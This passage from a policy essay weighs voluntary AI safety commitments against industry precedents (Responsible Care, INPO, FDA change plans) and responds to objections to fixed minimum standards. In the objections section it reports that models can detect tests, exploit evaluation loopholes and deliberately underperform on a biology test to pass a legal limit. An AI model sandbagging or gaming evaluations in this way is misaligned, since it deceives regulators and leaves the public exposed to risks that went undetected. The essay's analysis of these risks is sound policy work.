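A company could meet California's requirement to justify a revision, or the Code's requirement to explain it, with a sentence about "streamlining our governance processes". A list of changes is harder to keep vague because readers can check each entry against the old and new versions.

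The duty would take little work, since a company that has just edited a document knows what it changed. The AI Office could also check the lists from signatories of the Code, because it already receives every version.

The duty's main weakness is that companies could comply in form only. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but warns that a company could mark hundreds of edits without flagging the few that matter. Even the redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy did not indicate whether two of the five material changes strengthened or weakened the policy. Companies would also have to judge which changes are material, and a company that replaced three specific promises with one general promise could call the result stronger. A regulator would need to define these terms and penalise misleading entries.

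Even a perfect list would only show that a company had weakened its commitments, not prevent it from doing so. Exposing the change helps if customers, employees, investors or legislators respond, but not otherwise.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has tried voluntary commitments without penalties for companies that break them. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American industry's trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme and made participation a condition of membership. Members agreed to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention and process safety. In the early years they assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel anyone for falling short.

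Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using federal data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with the level expected for its size and line of business, then asked whether members of the programme improved faster than other companies.

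Members improved more slowly than non-members. They also polluted more than average for their size and sector when they joined, which suggests that some joined more for the programme's reputation than for its discipline. Emissions were falling across the industry, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress while falling behind non-members.

Members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a statistical method to try to separate the effect of joining from the characteristics of companies that choose to join. They followed more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

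The same researchers found a very different result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care reduced them by about three per 100 plants each year, or 69%. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's equipment and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A voluntary programme may help companies do what is already in their interest, such as learning from each other how to avoid explosions.

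For AI companies, this suggests that voluntary commitments will work better for some risks than for others. A developer loses directly if someone steals its model, so it has its own reasons to invest in security. If its model helps a terrorist make a weapon, most of the harm falls on strangers. Even for security, the company's own reasons may be too weak, because the theft of a model may harm the public far more than the company.

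The chemical association later required members to be certified by outside auditors. Lenox and Jennifer Nash had compared four trade association programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) and found that the threat of expulsion helped keep out companies that wanted only the reputation.

### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

American nuclear operators built a much stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. By the end of that year, they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that operates a commercial US reactor belongs to it. INPO sends teams, which include staff from other operators, to inspect each plant about every two years. It then shows the plant's rating to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting.

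Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why operators accepted this. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each company had a stake in how its peers behaved. INPO also had outside support from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant, and from the industry's own insurer, which considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

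At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure failed until a regulator with legal power stepped in. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987, the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a severe assessment of the company's management, and the two top executives soon left.

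In 2010, James Ellis, then INPO's president, described the industry's progress to the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In the early 1980s, a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year and ran at 63% of its capacity. By 2010, a typical plant had none and ran at over 91%.

That is a large improvement, but it is weaker evidence than the chemical studies because every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The regulator also tightened its rules in the same period, and operators gained experience and had strong financial reasons to avoid shutdowns. INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed. Acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

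| | Responsible Care in its early years | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | The members themselves | Visiting teams that included other operators' staff |
| Cost of a poor result | Little | Embarrassment before peers, higher premiums, possible action by the regulator |
| Outside minimum | Pollution laws, which the programme was meant to exceed | Federal safety rules and a licence for each plant |
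| Evidence | Comparisons with non-members | Change over time, with no non-members |

AI companies share some of the nuclear operators' motives, since a catastrophe caused by one model could bring severe restrictions on all of them. But most nuclear operators in INPO's early years were local monopolies that lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a plant. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. In the United States, at least, they also have no licence that a regulator could revoke, so an AI version of INPO would lack the regulatory backing that decided the outcome at Peach Bottom.

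### Objections to a fixed minimum

Many researchers doubt that anyone knows enough to set a good minimum safety standard for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that safety testing before release has become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model could score below a legal limit of 30% on a biology test by underperforming, and the regulator's approval would then make people less careful with it.

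This is a good argument against relying on a single test score, but a weaker one against having any minimum standards, since a law can require things that people already know how to check. For example, it could forbid developers from running dangerous agents in internet-connected environments, or from releasing a model before outside experts have had a set number of hours to attack its safeguards. The uncertainty also affects the thresholds companies set for themselves, and not knowing whether 20% or 40% is safe doesn't justify letting the party that profits from the higher figure choose it.

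A second worry is that rules become outdated. The EU and California both identify advanced models by the computing power used in training, which will become a poor guide if developers learn to build dangerous models with much less. The EU Act deals with this by letting the Commission change the threshold without a new law.

Medical regulation offers another way to keep rules up to date. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many AI-based medical devices before sale, and had authorised more than 1,250 by early 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes the FDA's "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer tells the agency in advance how it expects to modify a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but needs approval for others. An AI developer could similarly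 get advance permission to replace its tests with better ones, but would need a regulator's approval to raise a risk limit.

Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong, partly because it can order recalls. But the comparison is limited because most of the devices do one narrow task that reviewers can understand, and the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI.

Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. They have the experts whom standards committees need, and they can absorb the cost of compliance. A requirement that costs $5 million a year takes 0.01% of a company's revenue if it earns $50 billion, but 5% if it earns $100 million. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that major companies want the industry to lead the writing of safety standards. The EU Code also became less prescriptive during drafting. The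 third draft, in March 2025, dropped its key performance indicators and gave companies more room to choose their methods, according to LexisNexis (2025).

Regulators can reduce the burden on small companies by exempting those whose models pose little risk, and the Code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized firms. Regulators can limit large companies' influence by paying independent experts to take part and by publishing who proposed each change. Courts can also find an industry's usual practice inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugboats argued that they were not negligent for sailing without working radios, because few tugs carried them. The court held them liable, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment.

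Capture is also a matter of degree, because a large developer would find it harder to weaken a shared standard than its own framework. It can change its own framework without outside agreement, but to get a weak standard it has to persuade a committee that includes its rivals, academics and officials, and usually has to do so again when the standard comes up for review.
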